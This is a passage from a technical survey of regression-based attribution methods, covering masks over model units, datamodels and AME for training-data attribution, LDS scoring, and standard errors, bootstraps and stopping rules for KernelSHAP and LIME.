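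On microscope slides with billions of pixels, the method needed a median of 176 forward passes. The regression used 127 of them, leaving about 49 for the search. The method's maps separated tumour from healthy tissue with an average AUROC of 0.949, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This accuracy is probably due mostly to the search, because regions that only the regression identifies can receive at most 1% of the score given to those the search finds. The paper acknowledges that the search can miss redundant evidence. If a slide has two tumours and either one is enough for a positive result, blurring one may barely change the output, so the search may never test smaller regions within the square that contains it.

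### Designed masks for a model's internals

Most of the masks so far remove units completely. Erramilli instead considers interventions that push internal activations along chosen directions by an adjustable amount t. A mask a says how strongly to push each unit. Dividing the change in output by t gives a measurement of the form aᵀβ + w, where β contains the effects of very small pushes and w is the error. If the model is smooth, the error satisfies

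$$|w|\le \frac L2\,t\,E\|Da\|^2+\frac{\tau}{t}+\nu .$$

Here L bounds the curvature of the model's response, Da is the combined change in the activations for t = 1, and the average is over inputs. The constant τ bounds the measurement error before division by t, and ν bounds the remaining sampling error. A larger push increases the error from curvature but reduces the effect of measurement error.

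The density of a mask, meaning the fraction of units it changes, matters too. Let κ² be the largest value of E‖Da‖² among masks of a given density. The best size of push is then

$$t^*=\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{L\kappa^2}} ,$$

and the first two error terms together come to κ√(2Lτ). If the directions are orthogonal and every selected unit gets the same push, κ² is proportional to the number of units changed. Making the masks four times as dense then halves the best push and doubles this part of the error. On the other hand, sparser masks give fewer measurements of each unit and may make it harder to tell units apart. The bound includes this effect as a factor that multiplies the whole error and depends on the masks and the recovery method.

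Erramilli didn't estimate L or τ for a real model, or test every combination of density and size, so the bound explains the trade-off but doesn't show which density to use. It also doesn't cover outputs that change in jumps, such as a rating of the model's behaviour.

The main test of sparsity used a small transformer with 32 units, each a combination of a layer and a position in the text. Erramilli first measured every unit separately and found that four accounted for 98.4% of the sum of squared effects, which confirmed that the effects were sparse. The regression used orthogonal matching pursuit, an alternative to LASSO that adds one unit at a time and refits after each addition. With 12 masks, it explained 93.5% of the variance on held-out masks. Ridge regression, which doesn't assume sparsity, needed 32 masks to do as well. The real saving is somewhat smaller, because choosing how many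 units to keep required a separate validation set.

Finding the right units requires less accuracy than predicting outputs. In the synthetic system with 2,080 candidate terms, Erramilli added increasing amounts of noise to 96 measurements. With the smaller interventions, the regression still identified the interacting pairs at five times the noise level that made its predictions unreliable. A sparse fit may therefore give a useful list of important units even when its coefficients are too inaccurate to predict the effect of removing those units.

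### What a gradient gives more cheaply

Anyone with access to the model's internals can often avoid random masks. A single backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives the effect of a very small change in each unit. It typically takes about as much computation as two or three forward passes, regardless of d, and requires no sparsity assumption.

A gradient measures the effect of a small change, but removing a unit isn't a small change. In Erramilli's transformer, the gradient alone explained 94% of the variance on held-out masks for interventions of size 5, but 82% for size 8, where it consistently overestimated the effects. Multiplying all the gradients by one fitted number raised both figures to about 96%. Estimating this number from eight masks gave about 95% in both cases. Sparse regression explained about 97%, but used 72 masks to fit the coefficients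 and another 24 to choose how many to keep.

This combination of a gradient and a few masks looks like a good first attempt, but the evidence comes from one small model. Gradients have done worse on larger ones. In Shah and colleagues' tests on the ResNet-50, COAR reached a correlation of 0.65 when the masks removed 5% of components, while none of the four alternatives, including one based on simple gradients, exceeded 0.34. ContextCite with 32 masks also outperformed gradient norms, although a norm discards the sign of the effect and so isn't a fair test of gradients.

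Gradients also miss interactions between units that have no effect on their own. Hessian-vector products, which measure how the gradient changes along a chosen direction, can find these interactions. In Erramilli's synthetic system, 12 to 24 of these products plus one gradient recovered the interactions that had taken 64 to 72 masks. That system was exactly quadratic, so the products described even large interventions correctly, which they generally won't do for a real network. No gradient is available for a model behind a commercial interface or for an output such as a human rating, so the user has to rely on masks.

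## Attribution to training examples, where each sample is a retraining

When the units are training examples, every evaluation requires retraining the model, and the model's output also depends on the random seed. With a fixed budget, the user can either train on more subsets or train several times on each one.

### One pool of models for every prediction

To fit their datamodels, Ilyas and colleagues first train a pool of networks on random subsets that each contain a fixed share of the training set. They then run a separate LASSO for each target, with one coefficient per training image, and choose the penalty by how well the fit predicts the outputs of models held out from the regression.

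Training the models takes nearly all the computation, but one pool of models is enough to fit datamodels for all 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. When the target is a training image, the regression excludes every model trained on it, which leaves half the pool if each model trains on half the data.

The table gives the number of models for CIFAR-10 and for Functional Map of the World (FMoW), a set of satellite images with 21,404 training examples.

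| Share of examples kept | CIFAR-10 models | FMoW models |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500,000 | – |
| 20% | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 50% | 300,000 | 150,000 |
| 75% | 600,000 | 300,000 |

If training time is proportional to the number of examples, the first three CIFAR-10 pools required about the same amount of computation, and the last required three times as much. The 50% pool alone took about a week on a machine with eight A100 GPUs.

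That pool has six models per coefficient, enough for ordinary least squares to have a unique solution. But fitting all 300,000 models without a penalty gave a higher prediction error than fitting 10,000 models, one for every five coefficients, with the best penalty. Least squares with random columns adds about d/(n − d) times the noise variance to the prediction error, or 20% of the noise variance here.

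Ilyas and colleagues also compare the error at each pool size with a lower bound, the error of a predictor that returns the exact average output for every subset. The outputs of individual models vary around that average, so no pool, however large, can bring the error below this bound.

They checked the datamodels against the averages themselves by training 100 models on each of several new subsets. The correlation above 0.99 from this test pools thousands of target images. Some images are much easier to classify than others, so predicting each image's average output, whatever the subset, would already do quite well. Their plots of three random targets are better evidence because they show a clear linear relationship within each image.

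A harder test uses subsets that are unlikely to be drawn at random. For each target, Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 training images selected by the datamodel or another method, retrained, and compared the actual change in output with the predicted change. The correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on FMoW. They also used datamodels to search for the smallest set of training images whose removal makes the classifier misclassify the target on average. For about half of 300 test images, they found a set of at most 250 images, or 0.5% of the training data. Retraining confirmed that the set was large enough for over 90% of the 300 test images.

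The drawback of sharing the pool is that the errors in the datamodels of similar targets are correlated. A model that happens to do unusually well on one picture of a dog probably does well on other pictures of dogs too. So averaging the coefficients over many similar targets removes less noise than it would if each target had its own pool.

### What the subset fraction changes

The share of training examples kept in each subset, which Ilyas and colleagues call α, affects both the noise and the coefficients being estimated. Their example is an ordinary photograph of a plane against a blue sky. If every subset keeps nearly all the training data, it always contains plenty of similar planes, so the output hardly varies and no single plane gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes omit most of the similar planes, and the regression can then give weight to them.

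Suppose ten near-duplicates support a prediction and any one of them is enough. Each one matters only when the other nine are absent, so its coefficient is (1 − α)⁹ times the size of the effect. That is 0.39 at α = 10%, 0.002 at 50% and 0.000004 at 75%. If three images must instead all be present, each has a coefficient of α², which is 0.01 at 10% and 0.56 at 75%. (This is the author's own arithmetic, as are the other calculations in this section that name no source.)

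Ilyas and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations in which the data form overlapping groups. Small subsets gave better predictions for large groups, and large subsets for small groups. In the removal tests above, they used subsets containing 50% of the training set for CIFAR-10 and 75% for FMoW. They have no theory for choosing the best fraction in advance, and changing it requires training a new pool of models.

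### Averaging over fractions: the AME

One way to avoid this choice is to use several fractions. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, define the average marginal effect (AME) of an example as the expected change in output when it joins a random subset of the others. To draw the subset, they pick a probability p at random from a grid, then keep each example with probability p. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, every subset size is equally likely and the AME equals the Shapley value.

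An ordinary fit to zeros and ones would go wrong here. Masks with a high p contain more of everything, so the columns are correlated, and the fit would give more weight to some values of p than to others. Lin and colleagues instead give example i the entry

$$x_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt v\,p}\ \text{ if present},\qquad x_i = \frac{-1}{\sqrt v\,(1-p)}\ \text{ if absent},\qquad v = E\!\left[\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\right].$$

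This entry averages to zero for any given p, which removes the correlation between columns. The coefficients of the best linear fit then equal the AMEs divided by √v.

If only k examples have a non-zero AME, LASSO can estimate all of them from fewer models than examples. Lin and colleagues prove that, for n ≥ k(1 + log(d/k)) and a suitable penalty,

$$\Big\|\hat\beta-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt v}\,\text{AME}\Big\|\le C\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}$$

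with probability 1 − δ. The constant C depends on δ and on the range of the entries. The number of models for a given accuracy is therefore of order k log d, under much the same premises as the LASSO bound for text and network components.

The entries become unbounded as p approaches 0 or 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the Shapley value directly. Lin and colleagues keep p between ε and 1 − ε and prove that, if adding data never lowers the output, the vector of AMEs is within 4ε + 2√(2ε) of the Shapley values. At ε = 0.01 this bound is 0.32, which is loose for an output between 0 and 1. Training more models doesn't tighten the bound, and lowering ε to tighten it requires more models.

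The method was tested by planting poisoned examples in the training data and trying to find the ones behind a wrong prediction. Precision is the share of selected units that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned units that the method selected. The numbers of models are calculated from the reported constants, using n = c·k·log₂ d with c between 8 and 48.

| Task | Units | Poisoned | Models | Precision | Recall |
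|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, "Poison Frogs" attack | 4,960 | 10 | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in 20 images | 49,970 | 20 | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in 50 images | 50,000 | 50 | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| The same 50 images, fine-tuned | 50,000 | 50 | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| Handwriting, by writer | 3,578 | 10 | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet, by web address, fine-tuned | 5,025 | 5 | 740 | 100% | 78% |
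| Product reviews, by user, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 11 | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

The high precision comes partly from knockoffs, which are fake columns that are sampled the same way as the real ones but don't affect which examples the model is trained on. A real example is selected only if its coefficient exceeds its knockoff's by a margin, and that margin is set using the number of knockoffs whose coefficients exceed those of their real counterparts.

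These experiments favour LASSO because the experimenters decided how many examples would matter and used that number to choose the budget. Somebody investigating a real failure wouldn't know that number. The constants are also large. The product-review task used 2,600 models for 1,000 users, more than twice as many as ordinary least squares needs for a unique solution.

Fine-tuning the model trained on all the data on each subset takes less compute than training from scratch. But that model was already trained on the examples the mask removes, so the coefficients measure how much of their influence remains after further training without them. This was good enough for finding poisoned examples, but it differs from the quantity measured by retraining from scratch.

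Grouping the units also helps. Lin and colleagues first sampled groups of about 1,000 reviewers, then individual reviewers within them. They identified 60% of the poisoned reviewers with nearly perfect precision using 1,500 models, while the ungrouped method identified none with the same number.

### How many seeds per subset

Suppose we run N trainings in total, with r random seeds on each of N/r subsets. Choosing r involves the same tradeoff as choosing the number of background draws per mask, because a second seed takes a full training, just as a new subset does. The coefficient variance is again proportional to rσ_r² + σ_ε², where σ_r² is the residual variance and σ_ε² is now the seed variance, so one seed per subset is best.

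How much the seed matters depends on how the variance it causes compares with the variance between subsets. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports seed variance as a multiple of the between-subset variance, with noise removed from the between-subset variance. The median over targets was 3.43 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a question-answering task. For the median CIFAR-10 target, changing the seed therefore changes the output more than replacing the random subset does.

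Training on each subset with several seeds raises the coefficient variance less when training is more random. If a linear fit explained 90% of the variance between subsets, using five seeds per subset instead of one would raise the coefficient variance by 11% on CIFAR-10, 82% for GPT-2 and 138% for BERT.

That calculation assumes many more subsets than coefficients, and datamodels don't have that luxury. For ordinary least squares with random columns, the variance is closer to

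$$\frac{r\,\sigma_r^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{(N-rd)\,p(1-p)} .$$

With N = 300,000 and d = 50,000, using five seeds per subset instead of one leaves 60,000 subsets and reduces N − rd from 250,000 to 50,000. The variance is then five times as high, even if there is no residual. With six seeds, there are no more subsets than coefficients, and the fit breaks down. LASSO reduces this effect but still benefits from more distinct masks.

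Using the same seed for every training run doesn't remove the noise either. Removing a few examples changes the training order of the rest, and small differences early in training can grow. The output may then vary between subsets about as much as it would with fresh seeds. Fixing the seed makes the value function formally deterministic, but this variation becomes part of the residual.

The CIFAR-10 ratio also helps interpret the comparison between 10,000 and 300,000 models. If the ratio applies to Ilyas and colleagues' networks, the error of a predictor that always gave the average output would exceed the noise variance by only about 29%. A predictor with an excess below 20% does better, but it could still miss more than half of the variance due to the subset.

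### Scoring an attribution

Repeated seeds are useful for testing coefficients rather than fitting them. The standard test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). The tester draws new random subsets of the training set and adds up the attribution scores of the examples in each. For each subset, the tester also trains models with several seeds and averages their outputs. The LDS is the Spearman correlation, across subsets, between the summed scores and the average outputs, and it is then averaged over many target predictions. Because the LDS needs only a score for each training example, it can test methods that never fit a regression, including those based on gradients.

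When fitting a regression, seed noise pushes coefficients up or down at random, and these errors average out over many subsets. In a correlation, the noise adds to the variance in the denominator and lowers the score every time. Vary and colleagues write this for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation as

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where ρ is the correlation with the true average outputs, R is the number of seeds per subset, and λ is the ratio of seed variance to variance between subsets. With the CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a perfect attribution would score 0.48 with one seed, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with 20. For BERT it would score 0.98 with five. Adding subsets doesn't change any of these limits. A low score can therefore mean that the attribution is poor or just that training is noisy, and scores from different models aren't directly comparable.

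On any one target, the noise lowers every method's expected correlation by the same factor, so it doesn't change which method is better. It matters more for measuring how good the best one is.

Vary and colleagues remove this bias instead of averaging over more seeds to reduce it. They train at least two models on each subset, estimate the seed variance from the differences between them, and subtract its contribution from the variance of the subset averages. With a fixed number of seeds per subset, the error of the corrected score falls as 1/√N, where N is the total number of trainings. Their bound for plain averaging falls only as 1/N^{1/3}, even with the best number of seeds, because the N trainings have to cover both more subsets and more seeds per subset.

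Two seeds with the correction left less bias on CIFAR-10 than 20 seeds without it. The same method can reproduce the conventional five-seed score, including its noise, for comparison with earlier results. With two seeds per subset, it matched the accuracy of plain five-seed averaging using two to five times fewer retrainings.

The correction works on Pearson correlations, so the result is then converted to a Spearman correlation, which assumes that predictions and outputs are jointly Gaussian. Across 220 combinations of data, method and number of seeds, the average departure from the Gaussian prediction was below 0.006, though the outputs for the two language models weren't quite Gaussian.

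Using too few subsets causes a separate bias. With M subsets and a weak correlation, the expected Spearman coefficient is about M/(M + 1) of its true value, which is 20% too low for four subsets and 3% too low for 32. Averaging over thousands of targets doesn't remove the bias, because every target has it. Vary and colleagues use a correction from 1948 that combines the Spearman coefficient with Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement. With this correction, 32 subsets on CIFAR-10 were as accurate as 96 without it, and four came within about 3% of a reference based on 300.

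### Steering a frozen model instead of retraining

Most users cannot retrain a large language model even a few hundred times. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) keeps the subsets and the LASSO, but instead of retraining the model, it perturbs the trained model's internal activations and leaves the weights unchanged.

For each subset k, the method learns a small matrix a_k. A network B, shared by all subsets, compresses the activations h of one layer into a few numbers, and the matrix turns these into a shift of the model's output scores o:

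$$\tilde o_k = o + B(h)\,a_k .$$

Training adjusts the shift so that predictions improve on the examples in the subset and stay nearly unchanged on others. A third term in the objective rewards shifts whose effects add up across examples. To explain a new prediction, the method applies every shift in turn, records how much the loss changes, and runs LASSO on these changes. The largest case used 1,000 subsets for about 11.4 million training examples (d). If k = 50 examples matter, k ln(d/k) is about 617, so 1,000 subsets leave little room for the usual constant factor.

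Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on language models with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, computing the LDS from 500 predictions and 256 subsets. STRIDE's LDS ranged from 0.158 to 0.179. The best alternative, AirRep, which learns to score examples from their text representations, reached 0.141 to 0.159 on the three smaller models. On the largest model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours, compared with an estimated 116 for AirRep and 52 for the gradient method LoGRA.

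In the tests with instruction fine-tuning, STRIDE scored highest on two of the four collections, with 0.243 and 0.161. AirRep scored higher than STRIDE on the other two, with 0.211 against 0.193 and 0.461 against 0.400. On CIFAR-10, two gradient methods did better than STRIDE.

These scores are low in absolute terms. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variance in ranks, although seed noise in the retrained models may hide part of the agreement. More subsets may not help much, because each measurement comes from simulated retraining, and adding subsets does not remove the simulation's errors. According to the paper's introduction, the shifts are fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the training objective described in the paper uses no retrained models. The causal link to retraining is therefore weaker than the introduction suggests.

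The evidence for sparsity is also mixed. In the pre-training experiments, LASSO typically kept about 55 examples, but it is designed to return few non-zero coefficients, so this doesn't show that only 55 matter. For the fine-tuned models, LASSO kept far more, including about 33,000 of 100,000 examples on one collection. If that many mattered, k ln(d/k) would be about 37,000 subsets.

### Non-linear fits on the same budget

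Another way to get more out of each retraining is to fit a model that can express interactions. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, write the output as a sum of R products:

$$v(z)\approx\sum_{s=1}^{R}\prod_{j=1}^{d}(\alpha_{sj}+\beta_{sj}z_j).$$

Each product has a factor for every unit, so it can express an interaction among all of them with only 2d parameters. For example, the bicycle classifier is the single product z₁z₂z₃. PolySHAP instead needs a separate coefficient for each interaction.

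Heidari and colleagues prove that few products are enough in some natural cases. If a model answers each question correctly exactly when it has trained on all the facts the question needs, its average accuracy can be written with at most one product per question, however many facts each question needs. They also use a second form, the tensor train, which multiplies a chain of small matrices and suits cases where several sources supply the same fact.

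Both forms were tested on a task with 24 groups of training data. Each question required three steps of arithmetic, and some groups taught the same step. Each subset required training a small transformer from scratch. With 512 subsets, both forms predicted results for new subsets better than linear, polynomial and kernel models did with 1,024. With 1,024 subsets, the tensor train's error was 89% lower than the linear model's.

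With 1,024 subsets for 25 coefficients, the linear fit must already have been close to the best linear approximation. Nearly all its error came from interactions, and more retraining would not have reduced that error. But the task was built to contain strong interactions. The gain was useful but much smaller when the same group fine-tuned a model on factual associations, where the sum of products raised the explained variance on held-out subsets from 58% to 67%.

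So a non-linear fit can make better use of a small number of samples when there are a few dozen units and they interact strongly. It is much less promising for individual training examples, because with 50,000 of them a fit with three products has 300,000 parameters, as many as there are models in the main CIFAR-10 pool.

### Checking somebody else's attribution

Few organisations can train hundreds of thousands of models, so others may have to rely on attributions they can't reproduce. Karchmer and colleagues imagine a company that pays people for their data in proportion to its influence. The company computes the true coefficients, halves them all, and pays people half of what it owes them.

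Testing the halved coefficients on fresh subsets doesn't reveal this, because a mean squared error of, say, 0.22 may be the best a linear model can do. The data owners need to find out how far the error is above the minimum without computing the best coefficients themselves.

The protocol achieves this with two messages. The checker sends a request, and the company replies with its coefficients and some of the work needed to estimate the minimum error. The checker repeats a random part of that work. If both sides follow the protocol, the checker will, with high probability, get coefficients whose error is within ε of the minimum. If the company cheats, even with unlimited computing power, the checker will, with high probability, either reject the answer or still get coefficients that good.

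The checker needs on the order of 1/ε² retrainings, regardless of the number of training examples. Without the company's help, it would need on the order of 1/ε³. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 retrainings instead of a million.

Both sides must agree on the training set, the model, the training procedure and the distribution of subsets. The analysis also assumes a fixed random seed, so that the same subset always gives the same output. Exact retraining is difficult because different hardware can change the result slightly. An honest company can also fail the check if its own coefficients are too noisy, so ε has to allow for the error of a realistic estimate.

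The guarantee is also weaker for individuals than for the data set as a whole. Suppose independent fair coin tosses decide which examples each mask includes, and the regression codes presence as +1 and absence as −1. The excess error equals the sum of the squared errors in the coefficients. Lowering one person's coefficient by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the excess error, so detecting the change requires ε below 0.0025 and therefore at least 160,000 retrainings, ignoring constant factors.

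Errors in a single coefficient are harder to detect when there are more training examples. If the output has a variance of at most 1, the squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so with 50,000 examples a typical coefficient is no larger than about 0.0045. Setting a coefficient of that size to zero adds only 0.00002 to the error. The protocol would need about 2.5 billion retrainings to detect the change, far more than the 300,000 that Ilyas and colleagues used to compute the coefficients. It would therefore miss a company underpaying a single contributor, although it can catch one that halves everyone's payment.

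## Error bars and rules for when to stop sampling

A user can estimate how noisy a fit is from the same masks that produced it. The estimate gives each coefficient an error bar and shows roughly how many more masks would shrink the bars to a useful size. (Calculations in this section that name no source are the author's own.)

### Standard errors from the residuals

The sandwich formula for the variance contains the residual at each mask, which the user doesn't know. The fit supplies a substitute, the gap r̂_j between the measured output and the fitted one. With a weight w_j on each mask (1 in an unweighted fit), the estimated covariance matrix is

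$$\widehat{\operatorname{Cov}}(\hat\beta) = (X^\top W X)^{-1}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^n w_j^2\,\hat r_j^{\,2}\,x_jx_j^\top\Big)(X^\top W X)^{-1},$$

where x_j is row j of X written as a column and W is the diagonal matrix of weights. The square roots of the diagonal entries are the standard errors. A coefficient plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval.

This estimate is too small when n is close to the number of coefficients, because least squares fits the coefficients to make the gaps small. With twice as many masks as coefficients, the average squared gap is only about half the true residual variance. When there are only as many independent masks as coefficients, the fit is perfect and the estimated standard errors are all zero, no matter how wrong the coefficients are.

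Paired masks need a different standard error calculation because each pair acts as one record. On the census income data, pairing reduced the variance of KernelSHAP by a factor of 12.7, so treating the paired masks as independent would give standard errors about 3.6 times too large.

For unbiased KernelSHAP, Covert and Lee estimate the covariance of z·v(z) directly from the sample. They use Welford's algorithm, which updates a running mean and covariance after each mask without storing earlier masks.

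A similar formula in *Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* measures how much evaluation noise moves the coefficients, using the variance of v(z) estimated from several random background draws for each mask. It leaves out the variation from the choice of masks, which the paper argues is small because KernelSHAP has almost no bias. But low bias only means that the estimates are right on average over many sets of masks, and they can still differ a lot from one set to the next. If every mask has one fixed output, as when a missing feature always takes the same replacement value, the formula gives a standard error of zero. It agreed well with the bootstrap in the paper's experiments, presumably because ten draws per mask left a lot of evaluation noise.

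### Small batches

Covert and Lee needed another method for the original KernelSHAP, whose variance they couldn't derive. They divide the sample into batches of m masks, fit each batch separately, and measure how much the batch estimates vary. Since variance falls as 1/n, they rescale the result:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta_n)\approx\frac mn\operatorname{Cov}(\hat\beta_m).$$

For example, suppose a coefficient has a standard deviation of 0.2 across 20 batches of 100 masks each. The fit to all 2,000 masks then has a standard error of 0.2 × √(100/2,000), or about 0.045. Estimating the error this way takes no extra evaluations, because every mask is also used in the full fit.

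*Stabilizing Estimates* tried this with 20 batches from 1,000 masks, but it didn't work reliably, and some of the variance estimates were badly wrong. Batches of 50 masks are small for data sets that average about 20 features. Near the minimum sample size, the variance of a least-squares fit falls roughly as 1/(n − d), which is faster than 1/n. With 20 features, rescaling from 50 masks to 1,000 would overestimate the variance by about 60%. A batch can also lack full rank. Larger batches avoid both problems, but there are fewer of them, and a standard deviation estimated from five batches is accurate only to within about 35%.

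### The bootstrap and sampling without replacement

The bootstrap draws n records with replacement from the n already measured, refits the regression, and repeats this a few hundred times. The spread of the refitted coefficients estimates their standard errors. The bootstrap needs no new evaluations, though hundreds of regressions can be slow if d is large. With paired masks, the user has to resample whole pairs.

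The ordinary bootstrap can overstate the error when masks are sampled without replacement and the sample covers a large share of all possible masks. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement*, points out that once every mask has been measured, the Shapley values are exact and their variance is zero. The bootstrap would still leave out some masks and repeat others, so its error estimate would be above zero. In simple random sampling without replacement, measuring n of N masks multiplies the variance by 1 − n/N. If the sample covers half the masks, ordinary bootstrap standard errors are therefore about 1.4 times as large as they should be.

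Aanes proposes the Symmetric bootstrap, in which each measured mask appears zero, one or two times:

$$P(0)=P(2)=\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac nN\Big),\qquad P(1)=\frac nN .$$

With 20 of 40 masks measured, each bootstrap sample omits five, uses five twice and uses the other ten once. With all 40 measured, every bootstrap sample is the same and the estimated error is zero, as it should be. The method treats each mask size separately because the measured masks may include every mask of size 1 and hardly any of the middle sizes.

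Aanes compared bootstrap estimates with the actual variation over 300 runs on life-expectancy data. With five features and 14 masks, the Symmetric bootstrap gave slightly low standard deviations, while the ordinary bootstrap built into *shapr* gave slightly high ones. The Doubled half bootstrap, an older method for sampling without replacement, did poorly, and about 50 of its 300 resamples lacked full rank. With 16 features and 400 masks, the Symmetric and Doubled half bootstraps were both accurate, but the *shapr* estimates were too low for most features. According to the argument about sampling without replacement, they should have been too high, and Aanes doesn't explain the discrepancy. These results come from only one data set, so it is too early to say which bootstrap is best in general.

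### Error bars after LASSO selection

Standard errors from a refit after LASSO assume the user chose the units in advance. In the earlier example with 100 masks and a standard error of 0.2, LASSO kept only units whose estimates exceeded 0.7. The 95% interval for every selected unit, including any irrelevant unit selected by chance, therefore excludes zero. If a unit with a true coefficient of 0.4 is selected, its interval contains 0.4 only about 63% of the time.

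Refitting on fresh masks makes ordinary intervals valid again, but it uses part of the budget and gives no information about the units LASSO left out.

### Bayesian intervals and stability indices for weighted fits

BayesLIME and BayesSHAP, which Slack and colleagues introduced in 2020, replace the weighted regression with a Bayesian one. BayesLIME uses LIME's weights, and BayesSHAP uses the Shapley kernel. The coefficients start with a normal prior centred on zero, which the measurements update to a posterior distribution. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. The intervals narrow in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of perturbations, so the method can also forecast how many more perturbations it needs to reach a given width.

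The weak point is the noise model, which gives each measurement a variance inversely proportional to its weight. LIME's weights describe closeness to the original input, and there is no reason to expect the size of the residuals to depend on them. If the residuals are equally large everywhere, the intervals don't account for the loss of effective sample size. For 20 regions, coin-toss masks and a Euclidean kernel of width 1, they are about 5.6 times too narrow in large samples. The sandwich formula avoids this problem because it uses the squared weights and the actual residuals.

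In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) make the same assumption about the noise but don't use a prior. They run LIME several times on the same input and compute two indices from 0 to 100. The Variables Stability Index is the average percentage of selected features that two runs share. If two runs each select seven features and have six in common, that pair scores 86. For the Coefficients Stability Index, they find the percentage of pairs of runs in which a feature's two 95% intervals for its coefficient overlap, then average this over the features.

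The first index is easy to interpret, but chance alone gives a positive score, since two random selections of seven features out of 20 share 35% of their features on average. The second index is more misleading because a high score doesn't show that the coefficients are accurate. Two intervals of equal width fail to overlap only when the estimates differ by more than about 2.8 standard errors of their difference. If the intervals are correct, that happens in about 0.6% of pairs, whatever the number of perturbations, so even very noisy coefficients score above 99 when their intervals are suitably wide. A low score does suggest that the intervals are too narrow.

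In a test on loan applications, Visani and colleagues computed both indices from ten runs in 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop. After such a test, it makes sense to combine the ten samples into one fit, because its standard errors are about a third as large as those of a single run.

### What an interval covers

A correct interval indicates how far the estimated coefficients may be from the target coefficients. The target depends on the value function, the distribution of masks and their weights, and the interval doesn't account for uncertainty about those choices, such as how much the coefficients would change with blurred regions instead of grey ones, or with different background rows.

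It also doesn't cover faithfulness, because a linear fit can predict the output poorly even when its coefficients are exact.

A penalty can also move the centre of the interval. If ridge regression shrinks the coefficients heavily, repeated runs produce similar shrunken values, and the narrow intervals around them do not contain the target values.

Each 95% interval also applies to only one coefficient. With 50 coefficients, on average two or three of the intervals will not contain the true value. To be 95% confident that all 50 do, the user needs about 3.3 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96.

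### A stopping rule and a forecast

Covert and Lee stop sampling when the largest standard error is a small enough share t of the spread of the attributions:

$$\max_i \operatorname{SE}(\hat\beta_i) < t\,\Big(\max_i\hat\beta_i-\min_i\hat\beta_i\Big).$$

They suggest t = 0.01 as an example. Because standard errors fall as 1/√n, the current sample also gives a forecast of the total number needed:

$$\hat N = n\left(\frac{\max_i \operatorname{SE}(\hat\beta_i)}{t\,(\max_i\hat\beta_i-\min_i\hat\beta_i)}\right)^2 .$$

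Suppose 500 masks for 30 units give attributions from −0.08 to 0.42, with a largest standard error of 0.02. That error is 4% of the 0.5 spread, so a user who accepts 5% can stop. Reaching 1% requires an error four times smaller and therefore 16 times as many masks, or 8,000 in total.

Covert and Lee compared their forecasts with the number of samples that repeated runs actually needed. They set t = 0.005 for SHAP values on the census data, and t = 0.02 for both Shapley Effects on the bank data and SAGE on the breast-cancer data. Early forecasts were too high on average, but both this bias and the scatter shrank with more samples. They show these results in plots and don't give an average error. One likely cause of the bias is that the rule takes the largest of many noisy standard errors, which tends to be an overestimate.

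The rule fails when all attributions are nearly equal. In the bicycle example, the true spread is zero, so the forecast grows without limit. The rule can also stop too early when one attribution is far larger than the rest. With attributions of 100, 2 and 1 and t = 0.01, it allows a standard error of almost 1, which is too large to tell the last two apart.

### Values, top-k sets and rankings

How many masks are enough depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose two coefficients differ by Δ, and their errors are independent with variance τ²/n each. The standard error of the difference is τ√(2/n). For the gap to equal z of these standard errors, the user needs

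$$n = \frac{2z^2\tau^2}{\Delta^2}$$

masks, so halving the gap quadruples the number.

In the example with 30 units, τ² is 500 × 0.02² = 0.2. Suppose the four largest attributions are 0.42, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.10, and the smallest gap anywhere in the ranking is 0.002. The table uses z = 2.

| Goal | Requirement | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| The correct top three, in any order | Resolve a gap of 0.18 | The first 500 are enough |
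| The correct top two, in any order | Resolve a gap of 0.02 | 4,000 |
| Accurate values | Largest standard error of 0.005 | 8,000 |
| The correct full ranking | Resolve a gap of 0.002 | 400,000 |

A full ranking is usually not worth the extra masks, since the units that are hardest to rank matter about equally. *Stabilizing Estimates* compared feature rankings between KernelSHAP runs with 1,000 masks each, for a neural network trained on the German credit data. Features moved a total of about 60 places per pair of runs, and control variates reduced this to about 20.

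LASSO can make close attributions harder to separate. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) sampled three independent normal variables and set the output to x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, without noise. Ordinary least squares recovers these coefficients exactly. With 1,000 points, LASSO added x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs, although x₂ has the larger coefficient.

This happens because LASSO adds variables in order of their correlation with the part of the output the model doesn't yet explain. At the second step, that part still contains much of all three effects, which act as noise. A calculation from the variance of these correlations gives an error rate of 19%, very close to what Zhou and colleagues observed. Reducing the error rate to 5% would take about 3,500 points, or about 13,000 if the second coefficient were 0.725, which halves the gap.

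### S-LIME

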